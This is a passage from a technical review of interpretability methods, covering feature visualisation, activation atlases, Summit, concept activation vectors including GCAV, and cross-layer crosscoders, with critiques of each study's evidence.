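Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary trained network, InceptionV1. They reasoned that if a picture of the output unit for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same earlier units as photographs of cats. At each layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations produced by the picture and by the photographs. They rescaled the results so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 on average, and photographs of different classes scored 0.

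The visualisations scored roughly 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network, and the scores rose in the last third. A score of 0 means that, in that layer, a synthetic cat is about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of an aeroplane would be. A mismatch in the earliest layers might be harmless, since a synthetic image can have odd colours and textures, but the low scores continued into layers that are supposed to detect parts of objects.

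Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion seems too strong for hidden units. They tested only visualisations of output units, whose correct class is known, and a visualisation of a unit in an early layer passes through fewer layers where its processing could diverge from that of natural images. They also showed that someone with access to a network can change its visualisations almost at will while barely affecting its behaviour on natural images.

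In an earlier study, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could predict what activates a hidden channel. Participants saw reference images for a channel of InceptionV1, either synthetic images or photographs from ImageNet, then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel strongly. In the main experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, accuracy fell to 65% with synthetic images and 73% with photographs when only one reference image was shown. Participants who knew about these networks did no better than those who didn't.

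So the synthetic images are informative, but less so than photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had intended as a simple baseline. The test was also easy by design, because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of activation. It provides little evidence about inputs that activate a channel to, say, half its maximum.

The photographs may also have had an advantage because they came from the same collection as the test images. Suppose that a channel responds to fish scales, but most photographs of fish in the collection also show a person's hands. A participant who looks for hands will often choose correctly without knowing what the channel detects. *Feature Visualization* gave this as a reason to synthesise images, since the process adds things that activate the unit, rather than things that merely occur alongside them. Photographs may therefore help people predict a channel's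 response better than synthetic images do, while showing less clearly what causes it.

### Restarts, distant images and samples

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) examined how much the pictures vary, using a network that predicts brain activity from video. They synthesised images to maximise the predicted activity of seven brain regions, with five restarts for each. The type of image stayed the same across restarts while the details changed. For a region that responds to faces, for example, every restart produced facial features in a different arrangement.

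The image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like, so Bladon and Bent advise choosing examples by inspection. They took this too far when they replaced one of the five face images in their published grid with the clearest face they had ever produced. They also judged stability by eye, and stable pictures were not always informative. For a region that responds to places, all five restarts gave parallel lines that did not look like places. The best face image had a predicted activation of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a photograph of a face, so these optima can be far from ordinary inputs.

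Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, search deliberately for what restarts might miss. Starting from a unit's preferred image $x^*$, they look for an image $x$ that is as different as possible at some earlier layer $k$ while leaving the unit's activation nearly the same. The search tries to do two things at once:

$$\text{maximise } \lVert h^k(x)-h^k(x^*)\rVert \quad\text{and}\quad \text{minimise } |a(x)-a(x^*)|.$$

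In the cat-and-car example, it would find the car, with a 10% drop in activation. For 77 output units of an image classifier, the images that differed most in their pixels had on average 34% lower activation than the preferred image, which is too large a drop to call "nearly the same". The alternatives also depend on where we measure difference. Differences in pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast, differences at a middle layer changed texture, and differences at a late layer changed the pose of the object.

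Another approach gives up on the optimum altogether. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) ask how natural images would be distributed if the average activation had to reach a certain level and everything else changed as little as possible. The answer is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)},$$

where $p$ is the distribution of natural images and $\beta$ sets how strongly to favour high activations. Suppose that 1% of images show only a cat, 1% show only a car and the rest show neither. With $\beta = 10$, about 73% of samples from $q$ would be cats and 27% cars, so a handful of samples would probably reveal both. If cars were ten times as common, they would make up most of the samples, even though the unit prefers cats. The samples thus reflect what is common as well as what activates the unit.

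Zhou and colleagues draw approximate samples with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, and steer it with the gradient of the activation. They tested the method on 100 latents from a dictionary trained on the vision model DINOv3. Four people rated how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made the images. The samples averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for a form of activation maximisation and 1.95 for a method that steers a diffusion model through text prompts.

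The improvement is large, but the raters did not see sets of real photographs, which had worked better than synthetic images in the earlier prediction experiment. A clear shared concept may also come partly from the diffusion model, and the ratings do not measure whether people could use that concept to predict activations.

### Semantic dictionaries

A layer of InceptionV1 has hundreds of channels, so even perfect pictures of single units would leave a lot to look at. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* organised these pictures into semantic dictionaries, which pair each existing neuron with its visualisation and, for a given image, sort the pairs by activation. Unlike the dictionaries of SAEs, they are not learned. For a photograph of a labrador, the list might start with pictures suggesting a floppy ear, a dog's snout and fur, whereas the raw activation vector contains only numbers.

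The article used pictures rather than words because words lose distinctions. For example, InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors that seem to differ in how droopy the ears are and what surrounds them. It also combined the pictures at each position in the photograph into one, and repeated this across layers to show the change from edges to parts of objects.

These views do not solve the problem of scale. Combining all the channels at one position hides which of them contributed, and combining all the positions in one channel hides where it was active. Keeping both kinds of detail means looking at tens of thousands of neurons for a single image. The approach also assumes that a neuron means much the same thing in every image and that its picture shows this meaning. The article uses InceptionV1 because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, so these assumptions may fail more often in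 other networks.

### Activation atlases

An activation atlas covers many images at once and shows combinations of neurons that occur together. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, built one for a layer of InceptionV1 as follows:

1. Run a million training images through the network and record the activation vector at one random position in each.
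2. Project the vectors, which may have 512 numbers each, to two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
3. Draw a grid over the result and average the original vectors within each cell.
4. Synthesise an image for each average.
5. Label each cell with the class that its activations support most, as estimated from gradients.

For step 4, let $v$ be the average vector and $h(x)$ the activation vector of the image being synthesised. The search maximises

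$$(h(x)\cdot v)\,\cos^n(h(x),v),$$

which favours images whose activation points in the same direction as $v$.

The atlas of a middle layer has a region of animal heads that merges into fur, then legs, then the ground. In that layer, sand and water have separate cells that both support the class "sandbar". In a later layer, a single cell seems to combine sand and water.

Carter and colleagues also used the atlases to predict how the network would behave. When they compared the activations that support "grey whale" and "great white shark", one on the shark side looked like the red stitching on a baseball. They added a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale, and the classification changed to "great white shark". They then tested ten such patches on 1,000 images each, and about two fifths of the attempts produced the intended classification. Choosing the best corner and size for the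 patch raised this to about half. This is good evidence that an overview can reveal something true about a network, although they picked the comparisons themselves and report that other comparisons revealed no such patch.

Averaging can also produce combinations of features that were in none of the averaged images. In the earlier example, the activations were (3, 0) for "cat" and (0, 4) for "car". If the projection put them in one cell, their average would be (1.5, 2), which points in the same direction as "cat plus car", (0.6, 0.8). The atlas would show a mixture of the two, although neither image contained both. Larger grid cells make this more likely, but smaller cells leave more pictures to inspect.

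The projection loses information too. *VISTA* (White, 2024) measured this loss in similar maps of single latents from Gemma Scope. Each map arranged the 4,000 image captions that activated one latent most. On the best of the three maps described, about 32% of a caption's 200 nearest neighbours in the original space were still among its 200 nearest on the map, compared with 5% by chance. These figures may not apply to Carter and colleagues' atlases, which use a different measure of distance. Even so, the map was useful. The latent's automatic label was about muscles, but about 40% of the captions had nothing to do with muscles and clustered around words beginning with "m", such as "mustache" and "mystic".

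A more basic weakness of an atlas as a single explanation is that its layout depends on the projection algorithm and its settings, and on the size of the grid. Similar features appear in unrelated places in the atlases of two layers, and Carter and colleagues admit that comparing the atlases of two slightly different networks reveals very little.

### Summit

*Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) connects the layers instead of mapping each one separately. It summarises how InceptionV1 processes a whole class of images, such as all the photographs of tench, a kind of fish. For each photograph and layer, it takes the highest activation in each channel and records the strongest channels, up to 3% of the layer's total. It then counts how many photographs each channel was recorded for.

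Hohman and colleagues also count the connections between channels. For each photograph, they record which five channels in the previous layer contributed most to each channel. They combine this count with the first to form a graph with channels as points and contributions as links. They then use PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages, to select the channels that are important both in themselves and through their links. The graph shows each selected channel as a feature visualisation, with example photographs on request.

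The graph for "tench" contained many detectors for fingers, hands and people. The first detectors for fish and scales appeared in a middle layer, and none seemed to respond to a fish's eyes or fins. Hohman and colleagues checked the training data and found that most of the tench photographs showed someone holding the fish. Lionfish have venomous spines and people rarely hold them, and the lionfish graph had no detectors for people.

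This is a convincing account of what is active when the network sees a tench. Hohman and colleagues go further and conclude that the network *uses* the people detectors to recognise the fish. To show that, they would have needed to remove those channels and check whether the network became worse at classifying tench. High activation alone is weak evidence of importance. They themselves found five channels that were highly active for every class, including one that responded to the frame of the image, and had to exclude them by hand.

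Counting also loses information about which channels were active together. Suppose half of the photographs strongly activate "hand" and "scales", and the other half "water" and "fin". The channel counts would be the same if "hand" had been active with "fin" and "water" with "scales". Taking the highest activation in each channel also discards its position in the photograph. One graph covers nine layers, but each class needs its own, so the full summary of InceptionV1 consists of 1,000 graphs.

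### Which directions to picture

A picture of a unit shows one kind of input that activates it strongly. It doesn't show what other inputs activate it strongly, how the unit responds to weaker examples, or how later layers use its activation. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using such pictures to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always alongside real examples and other methods.

Unlike a saliency map, a picture of a unit can differ between two networks that compute the same function. The rotated copy from earlier has (−4, 3) where the original has (3, 4). The original's first unit records "cat", so its picture is a cat. The copy's first unit records the negative of "car", so its picture is whatever looks least like a car. But if we rotate the direction (1, 0) along with the network, it becomes (0, 1), and picturing that direction in the copy gives the same cat, because the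 activation along it equals the original unit's activation for every image.

Pictures could therefore help to match directions between networks whose activation values differ, if researchers know which directions to picture. Activation maximisation works on any direction but doesn't identify the ones that matter. *Feature Visualization* found that even pictures of random directions often looked meaningful, though less often than pictures of single neurons, and acknowledged that researchers had almost no idea how to choose directions.

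## One concept vector for all layers

Researchers can also start with a concept and look for a direction that represents it. For stripes, they can collect striped photographs and look for the direction in a layer's activations that separates them from other photographs. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) calls this direction a concept activation vector, or CAV. Unlike the entries of a learned dictionary, a CAV comes with a label, because a person named the concept first. But each layer needs its own CAV, and CAVs from different layers can give conflicting results. The Global Concept Activation Vector is an attempt to merge them into one.

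### Fitting a vector and scoring a class

To fit a CAV, a researcher runs a set of concept photographs $P$ and a set of random photographs $N$ through the network and records the activations at layer $l$. Kim and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The CAV is the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept. A simpler choice is the difference between the two averages:

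$$v^l = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}h^l(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}h^l(x).$$

In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) used a version that gives the same direction and found it 46 times faster on average than the usual classifier.

The next step, testing with CAVs (TCAV), measures whether the concept matters to a class such as "zebra". Let $f^l_k$ be the part of the network that turns layer $l$'s activation into the score for class $k$. The sensitivity of one image is the rate at which that score changes as the activation moves along the CAV:

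$$S^l(x) = \nabla f^l_k\bigl(h^l(x)\bigr)\cdot v^l.$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S^l(x)$ is positive. A score near 1 means moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score for almost every zebra image, while a score near 0.5 suggests no consistent effect. Since any two sets of photographs will produce some vector, Kim and colleagues repeated the fit with many random sets, typically 500, and rejected concepts whose scores did not differ significantly from 0.5.

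Kim et al. tested TCAV on networks trained to classify photographs with captions written on them. They measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to find out whether it relied on the picture or the caption, and the TCAV scores closely matched the result. When 50 people tried to tell from saliency maps which of the two mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. The experiment had only three classes, but it shows that CAVs can answer a question that saliency maps did little to help people answer.

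### Two layers, two scores

Suppose layer 1 of a small network has two numbers, one for stripes and one for fabric. Layer 2 caps the first number at 1 and copies the second. The zebra score is twice layer 2's first number, minus its second number.

The striped photographs are all of shirts, with an activation of (3, 1) in layer 1 and therefore (1, 1) in layer 2. The random photographs contain neither stripes nor fabric, so their activation is (0, 0) in both. The difference of averages gives a CAV of (3, 1) in layer 1 and (1, 1) in layer 2. Their lengths don't matter here, because the score depends only on the sign of the sensitivity. For four photographs of zebras, the sensitivities are:

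| Activation in layer 1 | Sensitivity in layer 1 | Sensitivity in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 2×3 − 1 = 5 | 2×1 − 1 = 1 |
| (1.5, 0) | 0×3 − 1 = −1 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | −1 | 1 |
| (3, 0) | −1 | 1 |

The TCAV score is 0.25 in layer 1 and 1 in layer 2. Three of the zebras already exceed the cap, so for them, moving along layer 1's CAV adds stripes that make no difference and fabric that counts against "zebra". In layer 2, the extra stripes still count. Both calculations are correct, but they measure the effect of different mixtures of stripes and fabric at different points in the network.

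Layer 2's score could only have been 0 or 1. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove in *E-TCAV* that a layer's score is always 0 or 1 when the rest of the network is linear, apart from an added constant, because every image then has the same sensitivity. The last layers of many image classifiers meet this condition. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) reports only scores of 0 or 1 for the last layers of two of its three networks. Some of the disagreement between layers may therefore arise because some layers can only score 0 or 1, while others can also score in between.

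Contradictions also occur in trained networks. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network on synthetic images of coloured shapes. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although the classifiers behind the CAVs were over 93% accurate in every layer. At least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest for only 23% of the scores they compared in the synthetic dataset, and for 14% in a classifier of everyday photographs.

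They also proved that CAVs in two layers can have exactly the same effect on every input only if the layers in between compute a linear function, plus at most a function that repeats at intervals of exactly the first CAV. Neural networks are unlikely to do that. In the example, the two layers give different sensitivities only because of the cap at 1.

### Building the global vector

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, start with the ordinary CAVs for each layer and combine them in three separate stages of training.

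Layers have different numbers of activations, so their CAVs differ in length. In the first stage, an autoencoder for each layer compresses the CAV into a code of fixed length (4,096 numbers in two of the networks and 2,048 in the third) and learns to rebuild the CAV from it. Unlike an SAE, this autoencoder compresses concept vectors rather than activations and has no sparsity penalty.

The second stage aligns the codes by contrastive learning, which pulls matching items together and pushes others apart. Here the matching items are codes $z_a$ and $z_p$ for the same concept from different layers. The others, $z_n$, come from vectors that separate one random set of images from another. The loss is

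$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(z_a,z_p)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(z_a,z_p)/\tau}+\sum_n e^{\cos(z_a,z_n)/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar codes. A second term discourages the alignment from changing a code's direction too much.

In the third stage, an attention step adjusts each layer's code using the codes from the other layers, and the method averages the results into one global code. A decoder for each layer turns this code back into a vector $\tilde v^l$ of the right length, which gives a TCAV score $s_l$. Training minimises

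$$\lambda_{\text{var}}\,\mathrm{Var}(s_1,\dots,s_L) + \lambda_{\text{cons}}\,\bigl(1-\cos(\tilde v^l,\hat v^l)\bigr),$$

where $\hat v^l$ is the vector decoded from that layer's own aligned code. The first term penalises differences between the layers' scores, and the second penalises moving away from the layer's own vector. He and colleagues gave the first term three times the weight of the second.

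The result is tested by running ordinary TCAV in each original layer with the decoded vector $\tilde v^l$. The "global vector" is therefore one code that decodes to a different direction in each layer, and it covers only one concept in one network.

### Consistency, localisation and robustness

He and colleagues applied the method to InceptionV1, ResNet50V2 and MobileNetV2, all trained on ImageNet. For each concept they used 50 images from the Broden dataset, a collection of labelled textures and objects, and ten random sets of 50 ImageNet photographs. The baseline was ordinary TCAV with separate CAVs. For "zebra", the mean scores and their standard deviations across layers were:

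| Concept | InceptionV1: separate | InceptionV1: global | ResNet50V2: separate | ResNet50V2: global | MobileNetV2: separate | MobileNetV2: global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.78 ± 0.19 | 0.70 ± 0.04 | 0.59 ± 0.07 | 0.60 ± 0.05 | 0.60 ± 0.15 | 0.60 ± 0.02 |
| Zigzagged | 0.65 ± 0.23 | 0.50 ± 0.03 | 0.58 ± 0.05 | 0.60 ± 0.05 | 0.62 ± 0.10 | 0.63 ± 0.03 |
| Dotted | 0.46 ± 0.22 | 0.37 ± 0.02 | 0.47 ± 0.06 | 0.48 ± 0.05 | 0.48 ± 0.13 | 0.41 ± 0.02 |

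The standard deviation fell in all 27 combinations of network, class and concept, sometimes by a factor of ten and sometimes hardly at all. (The paper also reports a "range ratio", but several of its values exceed 1, which the stated formula does not allow.)

He and colleagues also conclude that irrelevant concepts no longer receive inflated scores. For zebras, they count "zigzagged" as irrelevant. The claim fits InceptionV1, but in ResNet50V2 "zigzagged" ties with "striped", and in MobileNetV2 it scores slightly higher. Fusion can even remove a difference between two concepts' scores. For the class "honeycomb" in MobileNetV2, separate CAVs gave 0.57 for "honeycombed" and 0.47 for "stratified", while the global vector gave 0.51 for both.

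The evidence on localisation consists of heatmaps for three concepts in InceptionV1. With the global vector, the "striped" map concentrates on the zebra's body and includes less of the sky. He and colleagues judged this by eye, which the randomisation test for saliency maps has shown can be misleading.

To test robustness, they altered the "dotted" images so that their activations in one layer of InceptionV1 resembled those of "striped" images. The TCAV score for "dotted" in that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96 with separate CAVs, but only from 0.38 to 0.49 with the global vector. Averaged over all layers, the increases were closer, from 0.46 to 0.75 with separate CAVs and from 0.37 to 0.53 with the global vector. This is a single case, and attacking only one layer favours a method that draws on many. An attack on several layers at once would be a harder test.

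### When agreement is the training target

The main result is that differences between layers' scores became smaller. The main objection is that the third stage directly penalises these differences, so they would shrink even if the network did not use one concept throughout.

The small example shows how easily vectors can be made to agree. Changing layer 1's CAV from (3, 1) to (3, −1) raises its score from 0.25 to 1, the same as layer 2's. But using (1, 3) in both layers gives both a score of 0, which supports the opposite conclusion. The second term of the loss would favour the first solution because it stays closer to the original CAVs. But layer 1's new CAV means "stripes without fabric", even though the network hasn't changed.

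Experiments by He and colleagues suggest that the penalty accounts for most of the reduction in standard deviation. For "striped" and "zebra" in InceptionV1, the standard deviation was 0.185 with separate CAVs and 0.042 with their method's usual weights. It rose to 0.172 when they weighted the two terms equally, and to 0.192 when they gave the second term three times the weight of the first. Equal weights also raised the mean score from 0.70 to 0.84, so the measured importance of stripes depends partly on the choice of weights.

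They reply that the other loss terms preserve the concept's meaning. When they removed these terms, the scores collapsed to about 0.5 in every layer, which is consistent but useless. They also point out that the means mostly stay near those of ordinary TCAV, and that some of the original variation looks like error. For example, one layer of InceptionV1 gave high scores for "zebra" to every concept they tried. These are good reasons to include the extra terms. But the paper does not report how far the decoded vectors end up from the original CAVs, and even if they were close, that would not show that the network uses them.

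Aslam and colleagues provide some independent evidence that disagreement between layers can come from the fitting method. They measured agreement with the last hidden layer as 1 minus the average difference in TCAV scores. In one layer of a melanoma classifier, switching from the usual linear classifier to a difference of averages raised agreement from 0.74 to nearly 1, without any training to make layers agree. But in the same layer of a network trained on ImageNet, as all three of He and colleagues' networks were, the switch lowered agreement from 0.93 to 0.66.

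Other differences between layers are real. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained one skin-cancer classifier on ordinary images and another on a set in which 40% of the melanoma images had an artificial microscope lens added. They showed both networks images with the lens and measured how much of the variation in each layer the lens explained. Early layers represented the lens in both networks. The first network filtered it out about four layers before the output, but it remained prominent in the second up to the prediction. An auditor needs to see this difference, but a method that rewards equal scores in every layer could hide it.

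A more direct test would be to remove the decoded direction from each layer and check whether the network gets worse at recognising zebras but not other animals. He et al. leave causal analysis to future work.

### The choice of non-concept examples

A CAV describes how concept examples differ from other examples, so it depends on both sets. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, argue that researchers have largely overlooked the non-concept examples, although the choice of these is rather arbitrary and can strongly affect the vector. They also show that, in a deliberate worst case, an attacker who manipulates the vector can raise or lower the sensitivities of chosen classes.

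Suppose the random photographs in the example show plain clothes and have an average activation of (0, 2), while the network and the striped photographs stay the same. Layer 1's CAV is then (3, −1) instead of (3, 1), and its TCAV score is 1 instead of 0.25.

Nicolson and colleagues found a similar problem in a melanoma classifier. When they used random images as the non-concept set, the classifiers behind the CAVs for medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate. Using images that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature raised accuracy to 60–75%, but it also made CAVs with opposite meanings, such as "regular" and "irregular" blood vessels, unusually similar. They suspect this was because the opposites shared a non-concept set, and they concluded that neither choice of non-concept images gave meaningful TCAV scores.

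Using more random images from the same source helps only partly. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of the CAV falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ random images, but found that the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling. In the example, if the random photographs average close to (0, 1), three of the four sensitivities in layer 1 are close to 0, so a tiny change in the sample can flip their signs and move the score between 0.25 and 1. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the scores of several smaller runs. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, instead recommend fitting one CAV to all the data and replacing the count of positive signs with a smooth function, so that a sensitivity near 0 counts as about half.

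Neither remedy helps if the CAV represents the wrong thing. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted ordinary CAVs for 148 kinds of object. They then fitted a second set using only images *without* the object, with the first classifier's false positives as the positive examples. The first set recognised the objects with 81% accuracy and the second with 74%. The two vectors for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, so the ordinary CAVs probably relied heavily on things that tend to appear with the object. If the same things mislead the classifier at every layer, a global vector will combine the errors into one consistent answer.

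## One dictionary of features for all layers

A global concept vector covers one concept chosen in advance. An SAE learns thousands of features without anyone naming them first, but only at one layer. Researchers have therefore tried to train a single dictionary for all layers.

### Thirteen latents for three features

If a feature persists in the residual stream from layer 2 to layer 9, eight separate SAEs will tend to give it eight latents, with nothing to mark them as the same feature. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with five successive layers. Two features are present at all five, and the network combines them into a third that is present at the last three. Separate dictionaries need 2 × 5 + 3 = 13 latents for these three features, and a causal diagram consists mostly of arrows from a feature to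 its copy in the next layer.

One could merge the copies afterwards by grouping latents that are active on the same inputs. Lindsey and colleagues expect this to be difficult, particularly because SAE training is partly random.

Another reason to analyse layers together is that two neighbouring layers can each compute part of one feature, almost in parallel, because every layer adds its output to the same stream. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition. For example, one layer might contribute 40% of a "dog" feature and the next layer 60%. A dictionary of either layer's output would then contain only part of the feature.

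### Same direction or same inputs?

The simplest shared dictionary is an ordinary SAE trained on activations from every layer. Lindsey and colleagues trace this approach to Yun and colleagues. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) found that such an SAE reconstructs activations about as well as SAEs trained on single layers. But for any one token, a latent tended to be active at just one layer. Correcting for changes in the coordinates between layers did not clearly help.

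A multi-layer SAE treats a feature as the same at two layers if it has the same direction at both. Suppose "dog" adds (2, 0) to the activation at layer 1 and (0, 2) at layer 2. The SAE then needs two latents for "dog". If (0, 2) means "car" at layer 1, the second of these latents will stand for "car" at layer 1 and "dog" at layer 2.

A crosscoder instead treats a feature as the same if it is active on the same inputs. It combines the activations $h^l$ of all layers into one list of latents $z$, and rebuilds each layer with a separate set of directions:

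$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_l W^l_{\text{in}}h^l + b_{\text{in}}\Bigr), \qquad \hat h^l = W^l_{\text{out}}z + b^l_{\text{out}}.$$

Training minimises, on average over inputs,

$$\sum_l \lVert h^l-\hat h^l\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i\sum_l \lVert w_i^l\rVert,$$

where $w_i^l$ is the direction of latent $i$ at layer $l$. Multiplying by the lengths replaces the basic SAE's rule that every direction has length 1.

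In the example, one latent with an activation of 2 and the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds "dog" at both layers. The penalty is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, the same as for two separate SAEs with one active latent each. Sharing therefore saves a dictionary entry but does not lower the penalty. Joining the two directions into one long vector and penalising its length would give 2 × √2 ≈ 2.8, so a latent would be penalised less for covering several layers. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum of the two lengths in their experiments, partly so that they could compare the loss with that of ordinary SAEs.

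### The 18-layer experiment

Lindsey and colleagues trained crosscoders on all the layers of an 18-layer language model and compared them with sets of 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoders had a substantially lower loss. But each crosscoder latent needs weights for all 18 layers, so training a crosscoder takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs that each have as many latents as the crosscoder. At large compute budgets, the crosscoders needed about twice as much training compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

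The crosscoders needed far fewer active latents than separate SAEs to describe the whole model at a given reconstruction error. This is partly because a feature that lasts for ten layers counts once in a crosscoder and ten times across separate SAEs, though a shared dictionary is meant to avoid that repetition.

Most latents were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, often gradually. Their directions were much more stable between layers than chance would predict, but still drifted substantially, even across layers where the latent stayed strong. Some latents lasted through the whole model while their directions changed rapidly. This "feature drift" probably helps explain why latents in the multi-layer SAE were so often active at a single layer. It also means the residual stream does more than carry features forward unchanged. When Lindsey and colleagues compared activations before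 a feed-forward step with that step's output, they found many features in both, but often with rather different directions.

When a feature grows gradually over several layers, the cause could be cross-layer superposition, or one layer could be producing the feature and the next amplifying it. The crosscoder cannot distinguish these cases. Lindsey and colleagues present all these results as preliminary and did not systematically test whether people could interpret the latents.

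### How many layers does a latent depend on?

The length of a latent's direction at each layer shows where the latent contributes to the reconstruction, but not which layers determine whether it is active. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) measured both in crosscoders trained on eight layers.

A latent's "norm coherence" is the sum of its lengths over the eight layers divided by the largest of those lengths. It is 1 if all the length is at one layer and 8 if the lengths are equal. The average was above 7, which suggests that the latents span nearly all the layers.

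They then set one layer's activations to zero in the crosscoder's input and recorded how much each latent changed. Writing $h_{-l}$ for the input without layer $l$, the sensitivity of latent $i$ to that layer is

$$S_i^l = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{z_i(h)-z_i(h_{-l})}{z_i(h)+\epsilon}\right|,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Functional coherence is the same kind of ratio as before:

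$$c_i = \frac{\sum_l S_i^l}{\max_l S_i^l}.$$

Suppose that removing one layer changes a latent by 90%, removing either of two others changes it by 10%, and removing any of the remaining five has no effect. The latent's functional coherence is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/0.9, or about 1.2. If all eight sensitivities were equal, it would be 8. Standard crosscoders averaged about 2.

Demou and colleagues' measurement does not by itself establish their conclusion that standard crosscoders largely fail to find features that span layers. If a feature persists unchanged through eight layers, a crosscoder can detect it at one layer, rebuild it at all eight and describe it correctly, yet have a functional coherence of only 1. This ratio also ignores the size of the sensitivities, so eight values of 0.01 score as high as eight values of 0.9. The test changes the crosscoder's input rather than the language model,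 so it doesn't show how the model uses the feature.

Other results suggest a problem, however. Demou and colleagues tested four language models, and the standard crosscoders reconstructed activations less accurately than separate SAEs on all of them. On three, the crosscoders' latents were also worse at distinguishing categories of text.

### Shared factors and hidden layers

The proposed remedy, the fmxcoder, has two parts. The first links the weights of different layers. In a standard crosscoder, the weights for each layer are independent parameters. Demou and colleagues build them from shared factors instead. In the simpler of their two versions, the encoder weight between coordinate $j$ of layer $l$ and latent $i$ is

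$$E_{j,i,l} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} A_{jr}\,B_{ir}\,C_{lr}.$$

For each $r$, the numbers $C_{1r},\dots,C_{8r}$ form a pattern over the eight layers. All latents share this pattern, and $B_{ir}$ sets how much latent $i$ uses it. Changing these factors during training affects several layers at once. The decoder has the same structure. The main experiments use a more flexible "tensor ring", in which the effect of a layer pattern can also depend on the latent.

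The second part is random masking. For each token, training hides each layer from the encoder with 5% probability, but the fmxcoder still has to reconstruct all eight. At least one layer is hidden for about a third of tokens (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). A latent that draws on several layers can still work when one of them is hidden, whereas a latent that depends entirely on that layer fails.

On Pythia-410M, neither shared factors nor masking alone raised the average functional coherence much above 2, but together they roughly doubled it. Shared factors link the layers, but a latent can still depend on just one. Masking penalises that dependence, but Demou and colleagues argue that with independent weights it only adjusts the layers that a latent already uses.

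They trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on four models. The table gives the mean squared error of the reconstruction (lower is better) and the best single latent's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy. The F1 score is averaged over six tasks, such as identifying a text's topic or language.

| Model | Measure | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Shared factors only | Shared factors and masking |
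|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Error | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| | F1 | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | Error | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| | F1 | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Error | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| | F1 | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | Error | 1.58 | 3.29 | 2.03 | 2.07 |
| | F1 | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Both versions are clearly better than a standard crosscoder, but on Gemma2-2B they still reconstruct much less accurately than separate SAEs. Masking also lowers the F1 score by 5 to 9 points on every model. The latents trained without masking are therefore the best classifiers, yet their functional coherence on Pythia-410M was no higher than a standard crosscoder's. The improvement in classification seems to come from the shared factors rather than from latents that depend on more layers.

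The case for coherence depends more on what the latents respond to. In Gemma2-2B, latents with high functional coherence responded to US states and cities, or to words such as "regret" and "despise", while those with the lowest responded to digits or closing brackets. A language model classed 3,319 of the fmxcoder's latents as meaningful concepts, compared with 405 of the standard crosscoder's. Demou and colleagues warn that its classifications were not always reliable.

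All these dictionaries cover eight layers from the middle of each model, so extending the results to all layers is still an extrapolation. Each result in the table also comes from a single training run, so another seed might produce different latents.

### Cross-layer transcoders

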